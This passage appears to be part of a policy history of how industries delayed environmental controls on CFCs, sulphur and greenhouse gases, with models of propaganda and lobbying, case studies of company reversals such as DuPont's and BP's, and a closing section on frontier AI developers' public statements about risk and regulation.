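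Twenty scientists each run a study of 10 trials. By chance, about 17 per cent of such studies, or about three of the 20, will have four successes or fewer and make the safer product look worse than it is. A reader who sees only three studies, each with four successes and six failures, ends with odds of 1.5 to the power of minus 6, or a belief of about 8 per cent that the product is safer. A reader who sees all 20 will typically count 120 successes and 80 failures, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 40, about 11 million, and makes the reader almost certain that it is safer.

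The first reader wrongly treated three chosen studies as a fair sample. If the true rate were 40 per cent, about 13 of the 20 studies would have shown four successes or fewer. Finding only three is roughly what we would expect if the true rate were 60 per cent. A reader who knew there were 20 studies could therefore have reached the right answer from the same three results.

Most policy makers also hear from independent scientists. In this example, three typical studies with six successes each would exactly cancel the propagandist's three. A policy maker who follows five independent scientists would reach a belief of about 84 per cent. But if the field grows to 40 scientists and the policy maker still follows five, the propagandist has six or seven misleading studies to send, and the policy maker's belief falls below one in three. More research can therefore leave a policy maker who follows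 only a few scientists worse informed. Weatherall and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations. Under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

Larger studies produce fewer misleading results. The table shows the same 200 trials divided into studies of different sizes. A study counts as misleading if fewer than half of its trials succeed.

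| Trials in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 17 per cent | 3.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 per cent | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4 | 6 per cent | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 per cent | 0.03 |

A company that pays for its own trials has the opposite incentive. If it ran 200 studies of one trial each and published only the failures, it would have about 80 genuine results in which the safer product failed. But Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and readers can't dismiss the work as industry-funded. They also modelled a journalist who reports one result from each side in every round. This "fair" reporting never led policy makers to the wrong answer when the scientists had the right one, but it slowed them down considerably.

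The model suits questions that scientists answer with many small, noisy studies, as they often do in medicine. It suits ozone and climate less well because researchers in those fields shared the main errors. When chemists remeasured the hydroxyl reactions around 1980, estimates of ozone loss fell in all the atmospheric models together, so consulting every modeller would have given a minister the same low figure as consulting one.

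The companies' conduct in those disputes was closer to what the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose methods or topics already suit it. The tobacco committee paid for Wilhelm Hueper's sound research linking asbestos to lung cancer because a second cause of the disease helped to obscure the role of smoking. The American Petroleum Institute similarly hired economists whose models counted the cost of cutting emissions but left out the benefits.

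### When contesting evidence stops paying

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, the propagandist never stops. Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, instead asked how much a company would choose to spend. They assume the government sets pollution limits according to what citizens believe, even when scientists disagree. The industry can buy reports that its product is harmless, each at a fixed cost, and citizens give these the same weight as independent science.

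Each report divides the public's odds that the product is harmful by a fixed amount, say 2.25, the weight of one of the misleading studies above. When scientists are 50 per cent sure of harm, one report lowers the public's estimate to 31 per cent. When scientists are 97 per cent sure, one report lowers it only to 93 per cent, and after four reports most people would still think harm more likely than not, so the company would have to buy many reports before the rules changed much.

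In Bramoullé and Orset's model, the industry stops its campaign suddenly, which would explain why a long delay can end abruptly. In the example they plot, the industry spends nothing while scientists put the chance of harm below 30 per cent, because the rules are already mild. As scientists become surer, it buys just enough reports to hold public belief at 30 per cent, so its spending rises with the evidence. When scientists pass 97 per cent, the industry stops buying reports and public belief jumps from 30 to 97 per cent. Different costs and damages would change these figures but not the pattern, provided reports are cheap enough to be worth buying.

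The model also shows why a government might fund research for the wrong reason, to keep the public calm. In one example, the industry stops campaigning once scientists are 87 per cent sure, and the scientists start at 90 per cent. With no further research, the industry stays silent and the public is alarmed. A few experiments might lower the scientists' confidence enough to make campaigning worthwhile again, and the public is calmest, on average, after four. A government that wants a calm public would pay for those four and no more. An independent research agency would often fund so much work that the industry had no doubt left to use. *Manufacturing Doubt* (2018), a later version, adds that under certain conditions firms mislead the public more under an emissions tax than under a direct limit on emissions.

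In the model, citizens never find out who paid for a report, and industry cannot argue about cost or lobby ministers. Bramoullé and Orset suspect that an industry that stopped trying to persuade the public would turn to politicians instead. The Global Climate Coalition did roughly this after governments endorsed the IPCC's report in 1996, concentrating on the Senate and on arguments about cost and fairness. But this is only one case, and the coalition had lobbied Congress from the beginning.

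### How long the controls took

| Control | First finding | First joint expert assessment | Agreement without limits | First binding limit agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1977 | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Sulphur, Helsinki Protocol | 1972 | 1977 | 1979 | 1985 | 1987 |
| Sulphur, Britain (European directive) | 1972 | 1977 | 1979 | 1988 | First target 1993 |
| Sulphur, United States and Canada | Late 1970s | 1980 to 1982 | 1980 | 1991 | 1991 |
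| Greenhouse gases | 1896 | 1990 | 1992 | 1997 | 2005, without the United States |

Governments took 13 years to go from the first finding to a binding limit on CFCs, and also 13 years for sulphur in Europe. They took 101 years for greenhouse gases, but for most of that time nobody had proposed a control for industry to delay. Counted from the first joint assessment, the limit on greenhouse gases came quickest, in seven years, compared with eight for the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur and ten for CFCs.

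The dates therefore understate what the opponents of climate limits achieved. Delay can mean a late treaty, a treaty without limits or, as with Kyoto, a treaty that never binds the country that matters most. The table also leaves out the American ban on CFC spray cans, which took effect only four years after the first finding, despite a well-financed campaign.

### Disputing the science

Attacks on the science attracted the most attention and did the least to stop treaties. The Global Climate Coalition's weather report did not stop governments from agreeing in Berlin to negotiate binding limits, and its attack on Chapter 8 did not stop them from endorsing the IPCC's findings in Geneva the following year. The attack may even have weakened the coalition. Brulle thinks the coalition could no longer plausibly call the science uncertain after Geneva, and BP left within months.

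Scientific doubt also reached senior officials in the ozone talks. Di Gregorio describes under-secretaries at the State Department who were unsure in 1985 whether the United States should sign the Vienna Convention, because the science was unsettled. At the time, DuPont publicly opposed any agreement to limit output. The United States signed anyway, though the convention was easier to sign because it contained no limits.

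This tactic's most likely success was President Reagan's refusal to limit sulphur emissions in 1984. In his diary that January, he recorded the same doubt about the cause of acid rain that the electric utilities had been advertising since 1982. But no known document connects their campaign to his opinion, and his budget director was objecting to the cost. Reagan himself thought a solution would be "terribly expensive", so he might well have refused even if he had accepted the science.

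This test looks for a particular decision, so it may miss slower effects. If the coalition's press work led reporters to balance every climate scientist with a critic, it could have slowed the shift in public opinion for years, as the "fair" journalist did in the model, without changing any single vote. Nobody has measured whether the press work had this effect.

### Asking for more research

There is stronger evidence that calls for more research delayed decisions, because two heads of government gave unfinished research as their reason for not acting. Ronald Reagan did so in a letter to Canada's prime minister in January 1985, and Margaret Thatcher did so in Parliament in May 1984, citing a study that the Central Electricity Generating Board and the coal board were funding.

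The utilities played different roles in the two decisions. In the spring of 1983, just as other governments were calling for a 30 per cent cut, the British board offered to pay for the study. Without its money, Thatcher would have had no such study to cite. Congress set up the American programme, and the utilities only added their own research and promised answers by 1988.

The response to the research results suggests that a lack of research was seldom the real obstacle. When British scientists' estimates came to support the German demand in 1988, ministers argued about money instead. In the United States, the federal programme's findings were reassuring, but Congress passed strict controls anyway. The call for research probably delayed British action by about two years, from the meeting at Chequers to the 1986 decision to equip three power stations. Its effect in Washington is harder to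 estimate, because without it Reagan would have needed another public reason for delay but might easily have found one.

A request for time does not always cause delay. In 1975, the CFC producers asked for three years, which was close to the federal government's timetable, and the spray-can ban arrived on schedule. Their 1981 request had no end date. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025), a review of research on the climate talks, describes a framework that classes preferring further discussion to decisions as a form of obstruction. That classification is reasonable when the discussion has no end date, but a short wait for a result that will settle the question is prudent.

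### Forecasting high costs

The best private evidence for any of the tactics comes from the British cabinet papers of 1988 and concerns cost. The ministers who resisted the directive objected to its cost, much as Walter Marshall had, and did not dispute the science. Britain then obtained milder targets than West Germany had demanded. Marshall's estimates seem to have been honest, so the episode shows the influence of a cost forecast, but not of an exaggerated one.

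It is much harder to show that exaggeration helped these campaigns. The 1986 letter from the coal and electricity companies' front group predicted a 30 per cent rise in electricity rates, but John Dingell was already blocking acid rain bills in his House committee. The utilities also did not need the false figure to persuade Midwestern members, because the Congressional Budget Office expected large increases in some of their states.

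Some of the climate forecasts came too late to have influenced the Senate's vote on the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The coalition's estimate that the treaty would cost a family of four $2,700 appeared in June 1998, eleven months after the vote. The Charles River Associates figures came earlier, and Senator Chuck Hagel quoted them when he introduced the resolution. They are the most likely case of a misleading forecast influencing an important vote, but Hagel already opposed the treaty and presumably looked for figures to support his position.

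Industry also tried to make economic review a required step in climate policy. According to Brulle, the coalition told the National Association of Manufacturers in 1991 that it had secured a requirement in an energy bill that any response to climate change "be thoroughly evaluated" for its economic and competitive effects. Such a rule outlasts an advertisement because it gives opponents a chance to object to each new government proposal.

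Governments also changed their decisions when cost estimates fell, which strengthens the case that rising estimates influenced them. In 1986 DuPont admitted that it could replace CFCs within about five years, which made it easier for governments to consider a phase-out. Emissions trading had a similar effect on American acid rain policy because it gave a Republican president a cheaper way to cut sulphur.

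### Objecting that other countries are exempt

By September 1990 the coalition was telling Congress that any agreement had to include developing countries. Seven years later the Senate made this a condition in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, and the Clinton administration changed its diplomacy in response. At the Buenos Aires conference in November 1998, American negotiators tried to bring developing countries into emissions trading, hoping to satisfy the Senate, but failed. Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. Of the five tactics, this one is the easiest to trace from argument to decision, because the argument appears in the text of the resolution.

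This sequence of events does not show how much the coalition contributed. A lobby whose annual income never reached $2 million did not produce a Senate vote of 95 to 0 by itself. Many senators would have seen without its help that a factory moving abroad to escape a limit would take its jobs and emissions with it. The coalition helped round up support for the resolution and supplied a good deal of material for it. By late 1998 the Lewinsky scandal had also left Clinton in a weak position to fight for any treaty.

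The American objection that Kyoto exempted developing countries from binding targets outlasted the coalition. Allan's *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance* describes it as the main dispute of the climate talks from the 1990s onwards. The European Union went ahead without the United States and secured Russia's ratification by using its wish to join the World Trade Organization as leverage, which brought Kyoto into force in 2005. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, 18 years after Kyoto, governments partly accepted the objection. They dropped the sharp division between developed and developing countries and required every country to submit a contribution of its own choosing.

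Negotiators on CFCs answered the same objection much faster. In June 1987 Reagan instructed his delegation to accept a longer timetable for developing countries, to seek import restrictions against countries that stayed out, and to insist that most of the world's producers and consumers ratify before the protocol took effect. DuPont had also made its support depend on binding its European rivals. An objection to exemptions improves a treaty if the objector would sign once the exemptions are dealt with, but delays it if the objector would reject every version. The coalition mostly fits the second case. It opposed binding limits of any kind, and at Rio it demanded commitments that it had every reason to know developing countries would refuse.

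### Shaping a government's negotiating position

European CFC producers had the easiest task of the industries in these cases because one reluctant government could block the European Community's position. The Community held out for its cap on production capacity, and the Vienna Convention set no limits. The Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead is the best physical evidence that a company wrote part of a government's position.

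Even this evidence leaves doubt about whether lobbying changed government policy. A government that already wanted to protect its exporters would have asked them for a draft and resisted limits anyway. Influence is even harder to establish in Britain's electricity industry, because the state owned the polluter and it is hard to tell who was lobbying whom. The evidence that the coalition influenced President George W. Bush in 2001 rests on a line that officials wrote to please their visitors.

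*Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* separates procedural obstruction, which aims to slow or derail the talks, from substantial obstruction, which aims to influence what the parties agree. The European producers used substantial obstruction. The Saudi delegates at Madrid used procedural obstruction, and the chairman overcame it by inviting objectors to work through the text.

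Outsiders will usually struggle to see this tactic. *Fuelling Delay*, a Transparency International study based partly on interviews with negotiators, found that nearly one in six participants at the 2024 climate conference in Baku had not disclosed their affiliations. Many of them were linked to government delegations. Some will have had no connection with an industry, but the conference records don't show which.

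### Other reasons for delay

Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge in their history of tobacco that change might have been slow whatever anyone published, because smoking was part of the culture, doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies gave money to politicians. A model can show that a tactic could work, but not that it did. The same caution applies to ozone, acid rain and climate, where at least three other things held governments back.

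Honest uncertainty explains some of the delay. Governments understandably lost interest in CFCs when better chemistry lowered the estimates of ozone loss, and American and Canadian experts seem to have disagreed in good faith about how many lakes were at risk. But uncertainty can't explain decisions that governments made after their own advisers had told them the point was settled. In May 1984, four years before Britain accepted a binding limit, Thatcher's chief scientist described the acidification of lakes as fairly well understood.

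National economic interest explains countries' positions better than industry campaigns do. Norway and Sweden received far more sulphur than they emitted and wanted limits, while Britain, which exported most of its sulphur, did not. American CFC producers had already lost the spray-can market, so a worldwide limit cost them less than it cost European producers. West Germany fits this explanation less well. It went from opposing sulphur controls to leading the campaign for them within about a year, though its power stations had not changed. Public alarm over dying forests came first, and companies' interest in equal rules across countries followed from it.

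Some governments disliked regulation in general. Reagan's executive orders of 1981 and 1985 let the White House budget office hold up new environmental rules, and his administration used this power heavily. Yet Reagan backed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while refusing limits on acid rain until he left office. Di Gregorio argues that both decisions served American industry, and that the Vienna Convention was safe to sign because the White House could hold up any domestic rules that followed from it.

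Industry's position can explain why the CFC and acid rain cases ended differently, since the largest CFC producer had come out for a limit and the utilities had not. Dislike of regulation was common to both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Two cases are too few to show whether Reagan was responding to what the companies told him or to the interests behind it, which he could see for himself. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* credits a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who persuaded the American government and DuPont, and through them other countries. But the same White House didn't follow the advice of several eminent scientists to cut sulphur, so good scientific advice cannot have been enough.

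Campaigns seem to have mattered most where a government was divided or undecided. Clinton's officials wanted a climate treaty, but the Senate's conditions stopped them. Reagan needed little persuading to delay acid rain controls, and the utilities mainly gave him a respectable reason to do so. Brulle points out that the American government took no successful action to limit carbon emissions while the Global Climate Coalition existed. But Congress also failed to pass a limit in 2010, eight years after the coalition disbanded, so the coalition can't be the whole explanation, though other lobbies had taken its place.

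### Lobbying and the climate bill of 2009

The failure of the Waxman-Markey bill in 2010 is one of the few cases in which anyone has estimated the effect of lobbying. The bill would have cut American greenhouse gas emissions by 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020, mainly through tradable permits. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but the Senate never did. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, estimated that lobbying had lowered its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent according to UC Santa Barbara, Meng's university.

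Meng and Rode needed to know which companies stood to gain or lose, without relying on what the companies said. They used a prediction market in which people bet on whether the United States would adopt such a scheme, and the price of a bet roughly reflected how likely traders thought adoption was. If a company's shares fell when that price rose, investors expected the bill to hurt the company. They then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its recorded spending on lobbying.

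Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy institute. The two sides spent comparable sums, but lobbying by firms expected to lose from the bill, including Marathon Oil, Ford and Boeing, was more effective per dollar than lobbying by expected winners such as General Electric. Meng and Rode used this result in a mathematical model of competing lobbies to get the 13 points. They estimated the cost at about $60 billion, which is 13 per cent of the estimated $467 billion in worldwide damage from the emissions that the bill would have prevented.

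The 55 per cent is the model's estimate for a world without lobbying, and it depends on the betting market having judged the odds well. Meng and Rode also could not find out why the losers lobbied more effectively. They told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, that the losers might have been better organised, better informed about the consequences, or better at lobbying on related issues. They suggest giving free permits to selected opponents, which would reduce their losses and so their reasons to lobby against the policy.

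The estimate covers the total effect of recorded lobbying by both sides. It excludes advertising and grants to think tanks, and it does not separate the effects of forecasting high costs, complaining about China and attacking climate science, so it can't show which of the five tactics worked. It suggests that even a very expensive campaign on a closely contested bill changed the odds only moderately.

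Applying the 13 points to a treaty would be a mistake. Few countries publish lobbying records as detailed as the American ones, and there was no betting market on Vienna or Kyoto. A bill needs to pass only one legislature, but a treaty must be negotiated, signed and ratified by many countries, and a company can intervene at each step. Governments may also hold back without any encouragement from industry, because they are tempted to let other countries bear the cost of a shared benefit.

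Lobbying can also do more harm to a treaty when more countries are indispensable to it. If a hypothetical treaty needed ratification by three governments that decided independently, and lobbying lowered the chance of each ratifying from 55 to 42 per cent, the treaty's chance would fall from about 17 to about 7 per cent. If the treaty could take effect without any one of them, lobbying a single government might hardly change its chances. Kyoto's rules made the United States nearly indispensable, so the American withdrawal delayed the protocol and gave Russia a veto, but Russia eventually ratified.

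## Why some companies changed position and others did not

Nine companies resigned from the Global Climate Coalition between 1996 and 2000, according to the Climate Investigations Center: five oil companies, two carmakers, a chemical manufacturer and an electric utility. Resigning from a lobby group commits a company to much less than supporting a limit on its own product, as DuPont did in 1986, and it is not clear how many of the nine later supported such a limit.

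### Who left, and when

BP left in October 1996. Brulle gives that month, and the Climate Investigations Center also gives 1996. DeSmog lists the exit under 1997, but that entry seems to cover the whole series of departures, because it includes Ford and General Motors, which left in the winter of 1999 to 2000. GayToday, a news site, places BP's exit after a speech its chief executive, John Browne, gave at Stanford University on 19 May 1997.

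That speech is probably the source of the confusion. The Center quotes its best-known sentence as BP's reason for leaving in 1996, but Browne said it seven months later and didn't mention the coalition. GayToday also reports that DuPont left before BP. If BP left in 1996, DuPont may have left first, so BP's place as the first to leave is less certain than the date it left.

In his speech (Browne 1997, *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says*), Browne accepted that scientists had reached an effective consensus on a discernible human influence on the climate. He argued that companies should act once the possibility "cannot be discounted", without waiting for proof. He also gave a commercial reason: "when our customers are concerned, we'd better take notice". One oil industry figure said Browne was "out of the church", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive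 Breaks With Industry*. A Sierra Club campaigner offered "one cheer for BP".

Browne's promise deserved only limited praise. He promised to control emissions from BP's own operations, about 9 million tons of carbon a year. That was less than a tenth of the total, which was about 95 million tons including the fuel that customers burned. He expected solar power to add to oil and gas sales, not replace them. BP kept its promise. Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases* reports that BP met its first targets eight years early, though Environmental Defense was BP's partner in the scheme.

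Shell left in 1998 because its goals no longer matched the coalition's, according to GayToday. Common Dreams (2009) reports that both BP and Shell withdrew after protests. Staff at the association of foreign carmakers in the United States complained in an internal note that the coalition's message was "there is no scientific basis for global warming", and considered joining a more moderate group. The association also seems to have left in 1998.

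The largest group of departures came at the end. Ford left in December 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, the Southern Company and General Motors followed by mid-March 2000. Dunn writes in *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out* that this left no carmakers and only two oil producers. (Dunn counts three carmakers in this group alone, while the Center counts two for the whole period.) A Ford spokesman said that membership had become "something of an impediment" to the company's environmental objectives. In a 2001 report Ford also credited the scientific consensus, admitting that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s. The coalition blamed the departures on "a campaign of misinformation by fringe environmental groups".

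Brulle writes that a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action and shareholder resolutions (proposals that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting) pushed most of the large oil and car companies out of the coalition. He gives this only one sentence, so it is hard to tell which companies gave way to which kind of pressure. The cost of membership was surely not the reason, since the average member paid less than $40,000 even in the coalition's richest year. Bad publicity mattered more, and the coalition's papers show that members worried about it.

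### Did leaving mean supporting a limit?

A coalition official told Brulle that after Kyoto, many American companies thought the treaty "would never be ratified" and turned their attention elsewhere. On this less flattering account, they left because the coalition had achieved its goal.

The timing of the later departures supports the official's explanation. Ford, Texaco and General Motors left more than two years after the Senate's 95 to 0 vote, when membership brought them little benefit and still attracted protesters. DeSmog reports that the companies that left that winter said their position on the Kyoto Protocol had not changed. The explanation doesn't fit BP, which left three months after the American government backed a binding target, when a treaty looked more likely than before.

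Leaving the coalition also changed less for an oil company than it seemed to, because the American Petroleum Institute (API) was itself a member. A company could resign publicly and still be represented through its API dues. Companies could still be represented this way after March 2000, when the coalition restricted membership to trade associations.

By 2009 BP belonged to groups on both sides of the Waxman-Markey climate bill. One was the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies and environmental organisations whose proposals formed the basis of the bill. The other was the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was asking its members to send staff to rallies against it. Common Dreams reported that August that Greenpeace and another campaign group had written to the heads of BP and Shell asking them to stop the rallies.

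Still, some of the departures were more than public relations. *Winds of change* (2001), a study of the oil industry's climate strategies, found that multinational oil and car companies were increasingly moving towards support for Kyoto. BP's support for the 2009 bill meets the definition of a reversal, although it came 13 years after BP left the coalition. Browne's position in 1997 was not yet a reversal. He favoured market-based measures once governments had agreed on clear objectives, and called drastic restrictions on carbon "dramatic, sudden, and surely wrong". The record shows only that Ford, Texaco, Southern and General Motors resigned from the coalition.

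### Supporting a rule that hurts rivals more

Economists theorize that a company might want a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, or if it closes a market where the company earns little and opens one where it earns a lot.

A hypothetical company sells 100 units a year of an old product at a margin of 1 each. It could make a substitute with a margin of 4 each, but the substitute is more expensive, so customers would buy only 40 units a year, and only if they couldn't get the old product.

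| Situation | Units sold | Margin | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, everyone sells the old product | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| The company switches alone and most customers go to its rivals | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| A rule bans the old product everywhere and the substitute is ready | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| A rule bans the old product before the substitute is ready | 0 | – | 0 |

The company won't switch alone, because its profit would fall from 100 to 40. It would gain 60 a year from a ban that binds everybody. But if the ban came two years before the substitute was ready, the company would lose 200 and need more than three years of the higher profit to recover it. If developing the substitute cost more than 60 a year, the gain would disappear. A company in this position should want a worldwide rule with a long transition, which is roughly what DuPont wanted in 1987.

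Rivals' costs can matter even when nobody invents a new product. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives the standard formula for the profit of one of two firms that sell the same product and compete over how much to produce:

profit = (a − 2c + r)² / 9b

Here c is the firm's own cost per unit, r is its rival's cost per unit, a is the highest price any customer would pay, and b measures how fast the price falls as the two firms sell more. Because the firm's own cost counts twice and its rival's once, a rule helps the firm only if it raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as it raises the firm's own.

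Suppose two firms each choose how much of the same product to make, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm earns 900. If a rule adds 5 to the first firm's unit cost and 20 to the second's, the first earns 1,111 and the second 336, so the first should lobby for the rule. If the rule adds 15 and 20, the first firm still has lower costs than its rival but earns only 711, and both should oppose it. A firm therefore gains only if the rule raises its rival's costs by much more than its own, which may be why companies so rarely support such rules.

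Puller studied how this affects research. Regulators often tighten a standard when compliance becomes cheaper, so a firm has a reason not to discover cheaper ways to comply. A monopolist has only this incentive, but a firm with competitors may also want to make the discovery first and then encourage the regulator to tighten the standard. Unocal, an American oil company, did something like this. It applied for a patent on cleaner gasoline in December 1990 and showed its research to California's air regulator the following June. In November 1991 the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent. Unocal did not announce the patent until 1995, and courts then let it collect 5.75 cents a gallon from other refiners.

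Puller also uses DuPont as an example, citing its investment of more than $400 million in CFC alternatives. That figure comes from a 1993 newspaper article, six years after the Montreal Protocol, and Dugoua's patent counts also suggest that most of the innovation followed the protocol. Unocal fits the model better because its research came before the regulation.

Companies sometimes fail to block a rule and then find that it benefits them. Xcel Energy, the largest electricity supplier in Colorado, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required utilities to use renewable energy. Voters passed it, and Xcel found that it could comply easily while competitors with older gas plants could not. In 2007 Xcel joined the campaign for a stricter requirement. Companies that oppose a control may therefore be wrong about their own interests, and they can learn this by complying with a mild first limit.

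The theory does not explain why the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) recommended fitting cleaning equipment at three power stations in 1986. The CEGB had no competitors in England and Wales, so a sulphur limit could not give it an advantage over anyone at home. Its resistance to the European directive in 1988 is consistent with the theory.

### Six conditions

Accounts of DuPont's reversal suggest six conditions that might lead a company to change position. The table compares DuPont and the CEGB with the oil and car companies that left the coalition and with members that stayed, such as Exxon and the coal companies.

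| Condition | DuPont, 1986 to 1988 | CEGB, 1986 | Oil and car companies that left | Companies that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute within reach | Partly: candidates known, about five years' work needed | Yes: cleaning equipment, at a high price | No for oil: solar power cost about twice as much at peak times | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes: a monopoly | Partly: a few very large firms and many smaller ones | Partly for oil, no for coal |
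| Low margins on the old product | Yes | Unclear: a state monopoly could pass on its costs | No for oil: Browne expected growth to be very profitable | No for oil, unclear for coal |
| Credible threat of domestic rules | Yes | Partly: the threat came from Brussels | Weak in the United States after 1997, stronger in Europe | Weak |
| New evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside pressure | Yes | Yes, mainly from Norway and Sweden | Yes | Yes for Exxon, probably less for coal |

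New evidence appears in every column of the table, including those for the companies that stayed. No company moved without it, but BP and Exxon could read the same IPCC report, so the evidence can't explain why BP left and Exxon didn't. Much the same is true of outside pressure, though it probably had more effect on companies that sell to the public. Drivers can boycott a petrol station, but a coal company like Peabody has no such customers.

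The evidence of low margins is clear only for DuPont, and a single case can't establish that they mattered, because other features of the company, such as how little of its revenue came from CFCs, could explain its change of position equally well. The coalition's coal members had no other business to fall back on. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming and owners of assets that warming threatens. A mining company can't convert its mine to another use, so a strict limit threatens its existence, whereas DuPont risked one product line.

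The threat of domestic rules is a better-supported explanation because of evidence from two companies outside the table. ICI and Atochem made the same chemicals as DuPont, saw the same evidence about ozone, and belonged to the same small group of producers. ICI was also developing substitutes. But their governments had not threatened them with strict rules, they still had their spray-can market, and they resisted the limits that DuPont had accepted in principle. This comparison is stronger than any in the table because the companies made the same product, although it can't separate the effect of threatened rules from that of the spray-can market.

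The threat of regulation can also lead companies to support rules in order to weaken them. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (Srivastav and Rafaty, 2022) describes how high-emitting European industries endorsed the EU's emissions trading scheme during reforms to pre-empt stricter regulation. DuPont similarly preferred a mild treaty to a strict American law, but its change of position still counts as a reversal because the treaty bound the company.

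### BP and Exxon, and DuPont against itself

BP and Exxon sold the same products but took different positions on climate change, and the six conditions mostly do not explain why. *Beauty and the Beast?* (Rowlands, 2000) compares the two companies to explain the difference. *Climate change and the oil industry* (Skjærseth and Skodvin) examines ExxonMobil, Shell and Statoil, looking for causes inside the companies, in their home countries and in international politics. *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change* (Levy and Kolk, 2002) finds that local context influenced the oil multinationals' first reactions. This fits BP, whose chief executive noted in his speech that the British government was committed to making significant progress. Part of the home-country effect may just reflect the threat of domestic rules, but countries also differ in their voters, newspapers and habits of dealing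 with government.

A company's habits can't fully explain its positions either. Maxwell and Briscoe stress the influence of Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974 and thought it counterproductive to fight every environmental law. In 1980 DuPont broke with the chemical industry's trade association to support a bill that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites, but the same year it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist controls on its own product. In 1989, after promising to stop making CFCs, it supplied the Global Climate Coalition's first witness before Congress.

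DuPont, the company that had gone furthest on the CFC treaty, was helping to oppose the climate treaty. Its commercial interests had changed, not its managers' ability to deal with scientists and regulators. DuPont could hope to sell replacements for CFCs, while a limit on carbon dioxide would mainly raise its energy bills. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate policy to be harder because the cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly over many users, while the cost of cutting carbon emissions would fall heavily on a few industries.

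### Were the conditions chosen to fit?

The six conditions come from histories of DuPont, so it is no surprise that DuPont meets them. Each condition is either met or not, which allows 64 combinations, and the table covers four of them. A different list could easily explain the same four outcomes. Several entries are also judgements made with the outcome already known. For example, it is easier to call the CFC substitutes "partly" within reach when one knows that they became available.

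ICI and Atochem differed from DuPont on a condition that was visible in 1986, so comparing the three companies helps somewhat. A proper test would set the conditions in advance, list every company facing a proposed control, including those with no written history, and have people score each company on the conditions without knowing what it did.

BP's change of position casts doubt on whether some of the six factors are necessary. The company came to support a binding limit on emissions even though it had neither low margins nor a cheap substitute for oil. It sold natural gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal when burned in power stations, so it may have expected a limit to hurt coal companies more than BP. Browne did not give this as a reason.

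If a company met all six conditions and still opposed a control, the conditions would not be enough for a reversal. Such a case would suggest that something missing from the list, such as the company's leadership or home country, had decided its position. The conditions could still make a reversal more likely. Disproving that would take many such companies, and evidence that companies meeting few of the conditions reversed about as often as those meeting all six.

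American electric utilities met four of the six conditions that DuPont had met. By 1989 they could buy low-sulphur coal or fit scrubbers, the National Research Council had settled the main scientific question six years earlier, Canada and environmental groups were pressing them, and a new president wanted a law. They did not meet the other two because they were numerous and state regulators generally let them earn a steady return on their plants. Their trade association still opposed a limit, but one large coal-burning utility, Public Service Indiana, broke with the industry and backed both the limits and emissions trading before Congress passed the law. Other Midwestern utilities faced much the same conditions, so the six conditions can't explain why this one changed position.

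## What frontier AI developers say and publish about risk

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes the statement in its study of lobbying, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). None of the CFC, electricity or oil companies began by warning that its own product might be catastrophic, and DuPont took twelve years to accept even that CFC output should stop growing.

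The statement asked for no particular law, but OpenAI has since become more specific. In September 2026 its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people would judge right, and monitoring means checking that it does. He wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

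Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he did not think greatly speeding up such research was right for the field as a whole. His position resembles that of a manufacturer that won't give up a profitable product alone but would accept a rule that also binds its rivals.

Anthropic wrote the same month that it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared Anthropic's commitments with Google DeepMind's, which were more guarded. Anthropic promised that it "will notify" the American government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones, while DeepMind said only that it "aims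 to share information" with authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a serious unmitigated risk.

### What the companies reported about their own models

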